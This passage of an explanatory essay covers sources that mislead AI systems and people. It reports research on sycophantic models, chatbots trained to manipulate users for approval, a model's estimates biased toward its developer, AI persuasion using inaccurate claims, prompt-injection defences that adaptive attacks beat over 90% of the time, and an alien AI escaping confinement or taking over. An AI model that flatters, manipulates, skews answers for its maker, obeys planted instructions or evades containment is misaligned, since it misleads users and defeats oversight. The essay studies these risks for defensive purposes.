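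Later measurements suggest why ratings are a poor guard against this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a flattering model made people more certain they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants still rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so a developer who trained on those ratings would be rewarding the model for giving worse advice.

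Flattery can also appear without raters. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, the increase in sycophancy after fine-tuning ranged from zero in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.438 in Ministral-3-14B, although most of the training data had nothing to do with flattery.

The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained come closest to active optimisation, since they manipulated users selectively, according to the likely reward. But that reward was approval from users who had no interest in being manipulated. The harmful aim arose in training and wasn't copied from the source. It could still spread, because such a chatbot would be a malign data source for any model that later learned from its conversations.

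### Whether a learner has taken on its source's aim

None of these experiments shows a learner taking on its source's aim and pursuing it. To show that, researchers would need a source with a definite goal and a learner that had seen only the source's ordinary work. They could then put the learner in a situation the source had never faced and see whether it found a new way to advance the goal. They would also need a learner trained on similar work from an honest source, to check that the behaviour came from the goal. Most studies of subliminal learning use preferences for animals, such as owls, which are easy to measure but give a model little to plan for.

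The model that learned Hitler's tastes is a closer example. When asked about its plans, it talked about expanding Germany's territory, an aim its training data never mentioned. But it was answering in character, and the researchers had assembled the facts it was trained on themselves. No one reported that it acted on those plans or would have known how to.

A finding about ordinary commercial models is harder to interpret. Evans told Qureshi that his team had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Such an answer benefits Anthropic at the expense of a user who wants an objective estimate, and the user can't detect the bias from a single answer. The bias may have come from texts favorable to Anthropic, from the character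 Anthropic trained Claude to have, or from something else in its training. Without a comparison model that differs in only one of these, the result shows that the estimate is biased but doesn't establish a motive.

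## Consulting a source and limiting its influence

A developer who doesn't want a system to take on a source's habits could leave the source out of the system's training and let the system consult the source instead. The source's answers can still mislead the system, so the safety of consulting it depends on how much harm those answers can do to a system that only listens to them.

### Why free information shouldn't hurt

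In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free information before making a decision. Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner of the argument in 1931 (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

Let P(S) be the probability that a client gives to each state of the world S, and U(A, S) the value to her of act A in that state. Without the information, the most she can expect is

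max_A Σ_S P(S) U(A, S).

If she first learns an answer E, and then picks the best act given that answer, she can expect

Σ_E P(E) max_A Σ_S P(S | E) U(A, S).

The second amount can't be smaller than the first, because she could always ignore the answer and act as she would have without it.

By this argument, even a dishonest adviser can be useful. Suppose that half of all investments gain £100 and the other half lose £120. A client who bought without advice would lose an average of £10 per investment, so she would buy nothing. Her adviser recommends every good investment, but also 30% of the bad ones because they pay him a commission. If she follows his recommendations, she gains an average of £32 for each investment he considers. If he recommended everything and she knew it, she would go back to buying nothing and be no worse off than without him.

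The theorem also extends to people who update on uncertain information, as *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) shows.

### What a malign source changes

Good's theorem concerns the client's expected gain, calculated from her own probabilities. Suppose she believes that the adviser recommends 30% of bad investments, when he actually recommends all of them. She buys everything he suggests, expecting to gain £32 per consultation, but loses £10 on average. The theorem still holds, since she expected to gain, but it doesn't protect her from false beliefs about her adviser, which a malign source has every reason to give her.

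The theorem also assumes that the reasoner has unlimited computing power and immediately sees every consequence of what she learns. Real readers don't, so a source can influence them by choosing which consequences to point out and when.

Finally, the proof uses the same values U before and after the answer arrives, so it can't represent the harm of a source changing those values. The translator who reads a pamphlet and decides to hide its contents makes a decision that is good by her new values but terrible by her old ones. Christiano was most worried about this kind of harm.

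*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the unrestricted conclusion as clearly false and traces the problem to the proof's assumptions, one of which is that asking the question doesn't itself change the outcome. For example, if you ask your rival's lawyer how strong your case is, your rival learns that you're thinking of suing.

### Advice from a biased expert

A client may not be able to learn everything her adviser knows, even if she knows exactly how his interests differ from hers. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed expert who advises someone with different preferences, and shows that in equilibrium the expert in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

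Suppose a builder inspects a house and finds that repairs require a fraction m of the owner's budget. The owner knows only that m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She wants to spend m, and the builder wants her to spend m + b. If she spends y, her loss is (y − m)² and his is (y − m − b)². She can't check what he tells her, and he faces no penalty for lying.

With b = 0.1, the builder can't credibly report the exact figure. If the owner believed him, he would add 0.1 to it. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would add 0.2, and so on. But he may be able to tell her credibly whether the figure is above or below some cutoff a. If he says "below", her best guess is a/2, and if he says "above", it is (1 + a)/2. For him to be honest on both sides of the cutoff, he must be indifferent when m is exactly a. This means that the amount he would then like her to spend, a +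 b, has to lie halfway between her two responses:

a + b = (2a + 1)/4, so a = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The owner spends 0.15 of her budget if the builder says "below 0.3", and 0.65 if he says "above 0.3". When m is 0.2, he would like her to spend 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he tells the truth. Her average loss falls from 0.083 without advice to 0.031 with it. She gets most of the benefit of his knowledge from this one answer, but she can't get the rest by asking for more detail.

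More generally, the expert can use p different intervals only if 2p(p − 1)b < 1. With b = 0.01 he can use up to seven, and with b = 0.1 only two. The cutoff reaches zero at b = 0.25, and at that bias or above, nothing he says is credible. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) describes how this loss of information depends on the bias. Even when b is below 0.25, the client may learn nothing, because there is always an equilibrium in which she ignores the expert and he has no reason to say anything informative.

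A client's own research can make an expert's advice less informative. Moreno de Barreda (2010) found this in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, using a model in which the client has an imperfect signal about the truth. What the expert stops telling her may therefore partly offset what she gains from her research.

The model's assumptions about the adviser are too optimistic for a malign source. The owner knows b, and the builder only wants her to spend somewhat more than she should. Someone consulting a malign source may not know its goal, in which case they can't work out which of its messages to believe.

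### True statements chosen to mislead

One defence is to accept only statements that can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models like the builder's, where nobody can verify the message, from disclosure models, where a sender can withhold information but can't lie.

Disclosure can work well even when the source chooses what to reveal. Suppose every seller of a used car has an inspection certificate with a score from 0 to 100, and buyers know this. Buyers will assume that a seller who hides the certificate has a poor score. The sellers with the highest scores among those hiding them then gain by showing theirs, which makes buyers think even less of the rest, until nearly everyone has disclosed. But this depends on buyers knowing what the seller could have shown them, and the reader of the propagandist's burglary reports doesn't know how many other reports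 there are.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) described a "clever arguer", a salesman paid to talk you into buying a box that you can't open and that might contain a diamond. Everything he says must be true, but he can leave things out. For example, he might mention the box's blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds.

Suppose a box has ten such signs. Each is favourable with probability 60% if there is a diamond and 40% if there isn't, independently of the others. You start at even odds, and the arguer tells you about three favourable signs. If he had picked the three at random, they would raise the probability of a diamond to 77%. But if he looks at all ten and reports three favourable ones whenever he can, you have learned only that there are at least three. That is true of 99% of boxes with diamonds and 83% of boxes without, so the probability should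 rise only to 54%.

You can make this correction only if you know how he selects his statements and how many he had to choose from. You also need to be able to do the calculation, which even an otherwise ideal reasoner sometimes can't.

### A mathematician misled by valid proofs

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski showed how someone could mislead a reasoner using only valid proofs. He considered a mathematician who uses a computable procedure to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and updates them by Bayes' rule on hearing a proof. Real mathematicians do something similar. In Demski's example, someone who learns of the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is cut into pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size, may become less confident in the axiom of choice, which implies the paradox.

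Suppose a troll wants to lower the mathematician's confidence in a statement x that nobody has proved or refuted. The troll looks for a theorem y that she doesn't yet recognise as a theorem, and to which she would give at most 50% probability if x were true. Such a theorem must exist. If she gave every theorem more than 50% on the assumption that x is true, she would give every refutable statement less than 50%. An algorithm could then use her probabilities to tell theorems from refutable statements, which is known to be impossible.

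The troll then proves to her that "if x, then y". This is true because y is true regardless of x. Suppose she gives x a probability of 80%, and thinks y is exactly 50% likely if x is true. The proof rules out the case in which x is true and y is false, which had a probability of 40%. That leaves 40% for x and 20% for "not x", so the probability of x falls to 67%. Its odds have halved, from 4 to 2. After ten such proofs, they are at most 4/1,024, and her confidence is about 0.4%. To raise it again, the troll does the same with "not x".

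The troll can swing her beliefs back and forth as often as it likes without lying. It can also make her very confident in something that later turns out to be false, so the problem isn't limited to statements that nobody could ever settle. Demski worried less about actual trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves by looking at proofs in an unlucky order. One commenter pointed out that if each proof were immediately followed by one of the opposite kind, her confidence would stay within a certain range.

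A natural reply is that the mathematician should ask why someone is showing her these proofs. Demski addressed this reply in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* and extended his result to reasoners that try to model the troll.

### Eisenstat's repair

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a way around the original result, found by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat's reasoner imagines that nature announces true statements one at a time, drawing each from a fixed distribution and skipping any that contradict earlier ones. When the reasoner hears a proof, it treats the proved statement as the next announcement, so it updates on the order of the announcements as well as their content.

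Let μ(x) be the probability of drawing x. As long as x is unsettled, there is at least a μ(x) chance that the next statement from nature will be x. The reasoner's confidence in x therefore can't fall below μ(x), and for the same reason it can't rise above 1 − μ(not x). Its beliefs also eventually converge, and their limit depends only on which statements it hears, not on their order.

This guarantee is weak against a malign source. If μ(x) and μ(not x) are both 1%, the limits still allow the reasoner's confidence in x to be anywhere between 1% and 99%. The source can't affect the final beliefs by reordering its statements, but it may be able to affect them by permanently withholding some.

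Another option is to give up strict Bayesian updating. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. A comment on *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* describes this algorithm as untrollable but not exactly Bayesian.

Demski returned to selected evidence in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020). To interpret a statement properly, a listener has to consider why the speaker chose to make it. In the worst case, this could mean predicting everything the speaker will go on to say, which no reasoner with limited computing power can do in general.

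*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* offers a practical case in reply. Two camps of news sources each want to persuade you, and both include reliable reporters who accurately describe a filtered version of the same events. If one camp persuades you, you will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable, which makes you trust the first camp even more. You might have ended up on the other side if you had started with a different newspaper. One commenter noted that the essay doesn't prove this is unavoidable. Another suggested reading laws and court rulings instead of reports about them. That works when a complete record exists and the reader has time to read it, but such a reader hardly needs the news source.

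### How well people notice false claims

The best recent evidence suggests that people without a formal model of their source don't have a good sense of when someone is misleading them, at least in text conversations with strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

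Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI models shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. In the second experiment, the researchers let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still did better.

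How persuasive each group was depended largely on how many factual claims it made per conversation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

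The participants were there to talk rather than to check facts, and someone with money at stake might be more careful. The effect also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. But a decision made on the day, such as signing a contract, can't fade like this. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

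A source that answers questions can adapt its answers to the person asking, but it isn't clear how much more persuasive this makes them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports mixed results from earlier studies of personalised AI persuasion. One found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another found only small effects.

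Limiting how much the source could write made more difference. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 50 words per message, sent at the speed of a human debater, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. But participants also reported learning less, and the restricted AI still wasn't harmless, since the coached debaters were themselves persuasive.

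A stricter limit gives a firmer guarantee. If an adviser may answer only "yes" or "no", and the client decides beforehand what to do in each case, the adviser can bring about only two outcomes, and the client can check that both are acceptable. However, she can ask only about options she has already thought of. Christiano's proposal to split inputs into small pieces relies on a similar restriction.

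### Learning which advisers to trust

Someone who consults the same sources many times can also judge them by their results. In a standard method from the field of online learning, a learner gives each adviser a weight and reduces it whenever their advice turns out badly. If the loss on each decision lies between 0 and 1, then after T decisions with N advisers, the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of the best single adviser by at most

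√(T ln N / 2).

With ten advisers and 10,000 decisions, the excess is about 107, or roughly 1% per decision. This holds even if nine of the ten advisers are malign and coordinate their lies, as long as the learner eventually finds out how each piece of advice turned out.

In practice, that information often comes from other people, who may also lie. *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (Christiano, 2017) gives the example of a marketplace that recommends merchants with good reviews. A dishonest merchant can pay for good reviews, and the marketplace will learn to recommend him. Its algorithm works as designed but harms honest customers. This doctoral thesis, which Christiano wrote shortly before he described malign data sources, contains some of the clearest guarantees against them.

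He supposed that some unknown set of users H report their losses honestly and that everyone else may report anything. His algorithms ensure that the honest users do nearly as well as if they had known who the others were and pooled their data. For each way of making recommendations, a separate algorithm learns which users' reports to take into account. The average extra loss per honest user grows roughly as

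√(kα),

where k is the number of decisions per user and α is the fraction of users who are manipulative. Leaving out the constant, if 10% are manipulative, the extra loss is about 0.1 per decision after ten decisions and 0.01 after 1,000. The method offers little protection at first, which is a problem for anyone making a decision they will face only once.

Christiano got much better results by using a social network. That version replaces α with the fraction of honest users' connections that lead to manipulative users. If one connection in 1,000 does, the extra loss on a user's first decision is about 0.03, compared with 0.32 without the network. Creating thousands of fake accounts wouldn't help a manipulator much unless honest people befriended them.

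An earlier paper applies the same approach to people who deal with each other directly. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considered users who can do each other favours. A favour costs the giver 1 and is worth slightly more than that to the recipient on average, but it sometimes turns out to be worth nothing. If Bob gets nothing, he can't tell whether Alice was unlucky or never did the favour, and others can't tell whether Bob is lying about it. The protocol starts by letting everyone interact, then learns which pairs to separate and which to bring together again. With N users and T rounds, the honest users' total payoff falls short of what they would have earned by dealing only with each other by at most an amount proportional to

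ρ ∛(NT²),

where ρ is the most anyone can gain or lose in a single interaction. For k rounds per user, each dishonest user therefore adds a cost of order ρk^(2/3). Again leaving out the constant, this is 100ρ over 1,000 rounds and 10,000ρ over a million, so the cost per round falls from 0.1ρ to 0.01ρ. Christiano also proved that no protocol can avoid a cost of order ρ√k, because honest users have to lose that much just to gather enough evidence to identify a cheat.

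These guarantees hold for every possible set H at once, so Christiano didn't need to define honesty. H can be any group of people whose tastes are similar enough that they benefit from each other's reports. This helps with malign sources because a source that is malign for one group can be good for another.

The factor ρ matters most when a source is patient. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites the result from repeated game theory that someone may profit from building a reputation for being a type of person they are not. An adviser might be honest 999 times in order to cheat once. The guarantee still covers this adviser, but if the client could lose everything they own in that one betrayal, ρ is enormous and the guarantee is worthless. The client has to limit the stakes of each decision in some other way.

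The guarantees also require honest users to recognise a bad result, at least on average. In the persuasion experiments, people felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones. If a manipulative adviser's customers come away grateful, they will sincerely give him good reviews, and filtering out dishonest reviewers will not help.

### Raters who want to steer the result

Training a model on human approval involves consulting raters, who may have reasons to misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want the finished model to suit themselves. Each of k raters has a reward function that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. The developers want a policy that maximises the average reward over all raters. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can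 do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Neither of the two existing methods they examined is strategyproof, and for one of them they showed that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and pretends to care a lot about a feature that matters to nobody. The other raters express no opinion on that feature, so the exaggeration gives this rater a large influence over which policy wins.

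A method is strategyproof if it gives raters no incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow a single rater or choose between two fixed options. Either can be terrible for the group.

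They proposed a compromise based on the median. Suppose five raters weight brevity at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both the mean and the median are 3. If the last rater claims a weight of 25, the mean rises to 7, but the median stays at 3. That rater could move the median only by claiming a weight below 3, which would lower it when the rater wants it higher. Their method estimates each rater's weights from their comparisons, takes the median for each feature, and then chooses the policy that does best under cautious assumptions about the errors in those estimates.

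With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most that a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the temptation. The loss in average reward is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second, unless the number of comparisons per rater grows faster than the square of the number of raters. Human feedback is expensive, so this is a substantial cost. The guarantee also requires that developers can adjust the features independently of each other, which is often untrue. A more thorough answer, for example, is usually longer.

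The definition covers only one liar at a time, so it doesn't rule out manipulation by a group of raters who coordinate their lies. A strategyproof method also only encourages raters to report their true preferences, so it doesn't help when a flattering answer has misled raters into sincerely preferring it.

### Setting experts against each other

A judge who can't evaluate an expert's claims may be able to rely on another expert to attack them. If the propagandist with the burglary reports had an equally well-informed opponent, the opponent would publish the other 900. In general, if two advocates want opposite verdicts and both know all the facts, one or the other has a reason to reveal each fact that matters, even if neither cares about the truth.

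Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei developed this idea for AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). As in the game about the picture of a cat, two debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle it by checking one small claim. If each claim depends on two smaller ones and the debate lasts 20 steps, there are about a million possible claims at the last step, but the judge needs to check only one.

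"AI safety via debate" proves that if two debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly a vast amount of time. A judge who only checks a written proof from one side can settle only the problems in NP, a class that researchers believe is much smaller. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

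The guarantee depends on perfect play, and real debaters may miss a lie or fail to explain it. The debaters must also be true opponents. Two copies of the same model might share a bias that neither would expose, or cooperate against the judge. Finally, the judge has to decide the last small claim correctly, without being swayed by anything said earlier in the debate. The persuasion results suggest the judge could be swayed, because a debater could try to win by making more claims than the opponent has time to answer. But the participants heard only one side and had nobody to point out the false claims, so the results don't show that debate fails.

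### Information and commands

Developers of current AI assistants also rely on a simpler rule for instructions that an assistant finds in an email or a web page, some of which may come from an attacker. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Claude should treat such instructions as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email containing a request, Claude should take the request into account but shouldn't simply carry it out. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, similarly gives quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority by default. A user can still grant them some authority, for example by asking the assistant to follow the steps in a manual.

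The rule limits the influence a source has through instructions, but not the influence it has through false claims. Suppose an assistant is booking a hotel and reads a page that tells it to send the user's card number to a certain address. An assistant that follows the rule won't send it. But if the page falsely says that the hotel next door has closed, the assistant may believe it and book the wrong room without having obeyed any instruction. An assistant that treats text as information is back in the position of Good's reasoner, who benefits from information only with a good enough understanding of its source.

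Models don't keep to the rule reliably when attackers are persistent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against planted instructions and against prompts that talk a model out of its safety training. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. An attacker who can't practise on a copy of the system would do worse. Developers can reduce the damage by restricting what an assistant may do after it has read untrusted text. For example, they can require the user's approval before it sends messages or spends money. These restrictions make the assistant less useful for the tasks people most want to hand over.

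## The comparison with messages from alien intelligences

Suppose that astronomers decode a radio signal from another civilisation, and it describes an AI system more capable than any on Earth. Engineers who build the system will find that it works, but they can't know what it will do once it can act in the world. If the aliens designed it to serve themselves, the engineers may be giving them control of the planet.

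Christiano saw two ways to respond to malign alien messages. People could coordinate so that nobody used them, or they could "opt to let the aliens take over". Whether coordination is realistic depends on how such a message would work and how many people would have it.

### From fiction to research

The idea probably first reached a wide audience through *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 British television serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. As Turchin recounts the plot in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* (2018), a signal describes a computer and a program to run on it. The computer produces a genetic code, from which scientists create a young woman, and she and the computer then develop advanced military technology. People suspect the aliens' motives at first, but they want the technology too much to stop. In Stanisław Lem's novel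 *His Master's Voice* (1968), by contrast, scientists study a signal at length but never establish what it means.

The physicist Richard Carrigan brought the question into the research literature. In 2004 he warned that a hostile signal might infect the computers of volunteers helping with SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Programmers objected that nobody could hack a computer they knew nothing about. Computers keep incoming data apart from the programs they run, and programming languages are human inventions that a distant sender couldn't guess.

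In a second article in 2006, Carrigan described an easier route. The signal could contain designs for a device and bait to persuade people to build it. The sender wouldn't need to know anything about computers on Earth, because human engineers would adapt the program to run on them. Carrigan still thought a signal might infect computers directly, which Turchin considers implausible.

### How the readers would do the work

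Turchin describes one way this could happen. The sender first builds a beacon that is visible from far away and obviously artificial, so that astronomers look in the right direction. A weaker transmitter near it repeats the main message. The message starts with pictures, sent line by line as in early television, with a marker at the end of each line. Anyone who receives the message must have built a radio, so some pictures could show a transistor or a resistor next to a symbol for it. The sender can then use those symbols to draw the circuit of a simple computer.

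The program comes last. A very simple computer can run any program given enough time and memory, and engineers could simulate that computer on an ordinary machine instead of building it.

Even an honest sender might include programs. Centauri Dreams' *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021) points out that compression would let a sender fit more than ten times as many images into the same signal, though the images would lose some detail. The receivers would need a program to decompress them. A rule against running any alien code would then prevent people from seeing much of a harmless message.

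It is uncertain whether a message can teach its language to strangers. CosmicOS, a language for messages to aliens, uses only four symbols and is meant to be understood by running it as a program. A commenter on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* asked whether physicists who had never seen CosmicOS could decipher it without a guide, and nobody in the discussion knew of a test. The commenter added that success in breaking human codes is weak evidence, because codebreakers know the hidden text will make sense once they find the key.

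The size of the program could also be an obstacle. Turchin imagines a transmitter that sends about 100 bits a second. At that rate, sending one gigabyte, Carrigan's rough estimate for a human mind, would take two and a half years. A large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and sending 500 gigabytes would take nearly 1,300 years. The sender would need a faster transmitter or a "seed AI", a small program that improves itself once someone runs it, though nobody knows how small such a program could be.

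People would also need a reason to run it. Turchin suggests the message might promise cures, cheap energy or power over rivals. It might also warn of an enemy and invite humanity to join an alliance, or offer access to a galactic library if people build a better receiver. He accepts that such an offer could be genuine.

### What the sender gains

A signal travels at the speed of light and costs far less than a fleet of ships. Suppose that a civilisation starts to expand in every direction at speed v, and starts broadcasting at the same moment. Its ships fill a sphere, and its signals fill a larger sphere around it. If c is the speed of light, the share of the larger sphere that the signals have reached but the ships have not is

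1 − (v/c)³.

Ships travelling at half the speed of light could not reach 87.5% of the volume that a signal could. At 90% of the speed of light, the share falls to 27%, and at 99% it is only 3%. A message that took over other civilisations would therefore be most valuable to a sender with slow ships. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have argued that an advanced civilisation could travel at close to the speed of light, which would leave little for signals to gain. Christiano didn't think anyone could be more than 90% confident that colonisation would be faster than 0.9c.

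A program that turns each civilisation it reaches into another transmitter will spread even if it wasn't designed for conquest. Turchin suggests that one might begin as a harmless research project and change by accident, much as a cell becomes cancerous. He estimates that one civilisation taken over by such a program, among ten million ordinary ones, would send about half of all signals. This assumes that ordinary civilisations devote about one part in 100 million of their resources to messages, as humanity does, and that the one taken over devotes a tenth, which is ten million times as much.

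This estimate matters even if most aliens are kind, because astronomers are most likely to find signals from whoever transmits most, and programs that spread themselves transmit most.

### Inspecting the message or locking it up

The astronomers Michael Hippke and John Learned argued in 2018 that nobody can be certain a complex message is safe. According to their abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Malware from Space* (2018), people may need computers to display and understand such a message, and those who want to avoid the risk would have to destroy it. The journalist Alasdair Wilkins explains that, in their view, people could print out a simple text or picture and judge it by eye, but couldn't do this with anything much more complicated.

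A result in computer science supports this caution about programs. No procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever take a particular action. People can still prove that some programs are safe, especially those written to be easy to check, but a hostile sender would have no reason to write one that way.

Printing the message protects the computers but not the readers. A page of plain text can contain an argument that persuades someone to build a machine, and Christiano worried about this kind of attack in the case of translators. Hippke and Learned's distinction works only if simple messages can't be persuasive.

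People might instead run the alien AI on an isolated computer and only ask it questions. Hippke and Learned expected this to fail eventually. In the passage that Decoherency (2018) quotes, they doubted that a democratic government could keep the AI locked up if most of its citizens wanted it released. They added that if there is some chance of escape in every period, the AI will eventually get out. For example, a 1% chance each year gives an 87% chance of escape within 200 years.

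Their conclusion doesn't follow just from a non-zero chance of escape. If the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total probability of escape would never exceed 2%. But to keep the chance falling, people would have to improve the prison faster than the prisoner learned to escape.

### The least cautious receiver

Anyone with a suitable telescope could receive the same signal. Turchin thinks a private dish one to three metres across might pick it up if the source and frequency became known and the signal was strong enough. Most people who had the program might refuse to run it, but this wouldn't help if one person ran it out of curiosity.

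Suppose each group with a copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of running it. If ten groups have copies, the probability that at least one runs it is about 1%. With 10,000 groups, it is more than 99.99%. The groups wouldn't be fully independent, since a convincing public warning could make all of them more careful, but the number of copies could still matter more than how careful the average group is.

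Fear of rivals could make cautious groups run the program too. If one country had the message, others would rush to obtain it, because they couldn't trust that country's promise not to use it. Each government might prefer that nobody run the program, but still run it to avoid being second. Christiano's first option therefore requires nearly everyone who can receive the signal to join an agreement and trust each other to keep it.

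### What the protocols require

SETI researchers' own rules don't provide such an agreement. *Could a single alien message destroy us?*, a 2022 video script first drafted by Matthew Barnett, discusses a protocol that the SETI Permanent Study Group of the International Academy of Astronautics adopted unanimously in 2010. Under the protocol, discoverers should verify a signal and then report it openly to the public, scientists and the United Nations, including any information found in it. Turchin describes the protocol's main requirement as not replying. Neither rule provides for checking whether a message is dangerous before its release.

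Astronomers who detect a signal have a good reason to disclose it, since others have to observe it to confirm that it is real. Unfortunately, telling them where to look also lets them receive the message.

Turchin proposes that discoverers keep a message's source and content within a small group, and that nobody follow its instructions or run its programs. If the message proved dangerous, a satellite could jam the signal. He would prefer to postpone the search until humanity has its own advanced AI to examine any messages found. Alexander Panov, who discussed this with him, thought that postponement wouldn't work and that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. The video script suggests a committee that could seal a message for decades and then reconsider.

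Delay would be most useful if people could learn more about the message in the meantime. Barnett gives the example of a signal arriving in 1932, when radio astronomy was beginning and nobody had a computer capable of running an AI, so people would have had decades to study it. A clever sender might therefore make its message detectable only to civilisations that already had powerful computers.

### How likely such a message is

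Barnett put the risk that listening to aliens will cause human extinction in the next 1,000 years at 0.1–0.2%. He thought there was a 99% chance that at least one of the arguments against the danger was right, and a 10–20% chance of extinction if they were all wrong. He called the estimate highly non-robust. *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, an earlier version of Turchin's article, gives 1%, while the later version calls the risk minor. One of Barnett's readers thought the risk was more like trillionths of a percent. Schneier, a security expert, thought people were more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs.

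These numbers are mostly guesses, but the absence of any signal so far is real evidence. A civilisation that had taken over many galaxies should be visible. Dai pointed out that a deliberate beacon should be even easier to find, because ordinary sky surveys already detect quasars across the universe. Barnett suggested that senders might hide from less advanced civilisations, which would explain the silence, but he admitted that this could look like an attempt to avoid being proved wrong.

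The comparison with human data doesn't depend on these estimates. Knowing what people should do with a useful message from a stranger could be instructive even if no such message ever arrives.

### The case for running the program

A civilisation that expects its own AI to destroy it has less to lose. Turchin imagines that humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving on its own, and receives a program with a 50% chance of saving it and a 50% chance of killing everyone. Running the program raises the chance of survival fifty-fold. More generally, if survival is all that matters and the program's success or failure settles the outcome, people should run it when

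q > s,

where q is the probability that the program would save them and s is their chance of surviving without it.

The 50% in this example is hard to reconcile with Turchin's own argument about who sends the most signals. If there were 1,000 hostile programs for every helpful one, and people were equally likely to receive any of them, q would be about 0.1%. Running the program would then make survival ten times less likely, even for a civilisation in such a desperate position. An attractive offer wouldn't be much evidence of good intentions either, because a hostile sender would make one too.

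Christiano also made a case for listening, for a different reason. He wrote that if humans are likely to build misaligned AI, listening to an alien message could be a "hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. If the aliens had failed to align their AI, the outcome would be bad. If they had succeeded, he thought humans should be happy for that AI to take over Earth, because from behind a veil of ignorance "we might have been in their place". Reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance means judging a principle as if you didn't know which of the people affected you would be.

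The "friendly" AI in this argument is friendly to the aliens who built it and might not look after humans. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* cites Christiano but presents the alien AI as possibly the only way for humans to avoid extinction. Christiano's own reasoning depends on caring what happens to the universe, whoever is in charge. He said listening might have positive effects if humanity's prospects of aligning AI looked worse than average. Someone who thinks humans are about as likely to succeed as other civilisations gets no reason from this argument to hand over control.

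Christiano acknowledged that the argument takes a cooperative stance towards aliens, and said it was complicated whether this was correct. Possible justifications included a moral one and acausal trade, the idea that parties who can't communicate may still cooperate because each can reason about what the other would do. Dai remained sceptical. A commenter on *Could a single alien message destroy us?* suggested a similar bargain, in which humans would commit to sending only friendly messages and might then infer that many civilisations in the same position had done so too. The commenter wasn't sure this would be a good deal.

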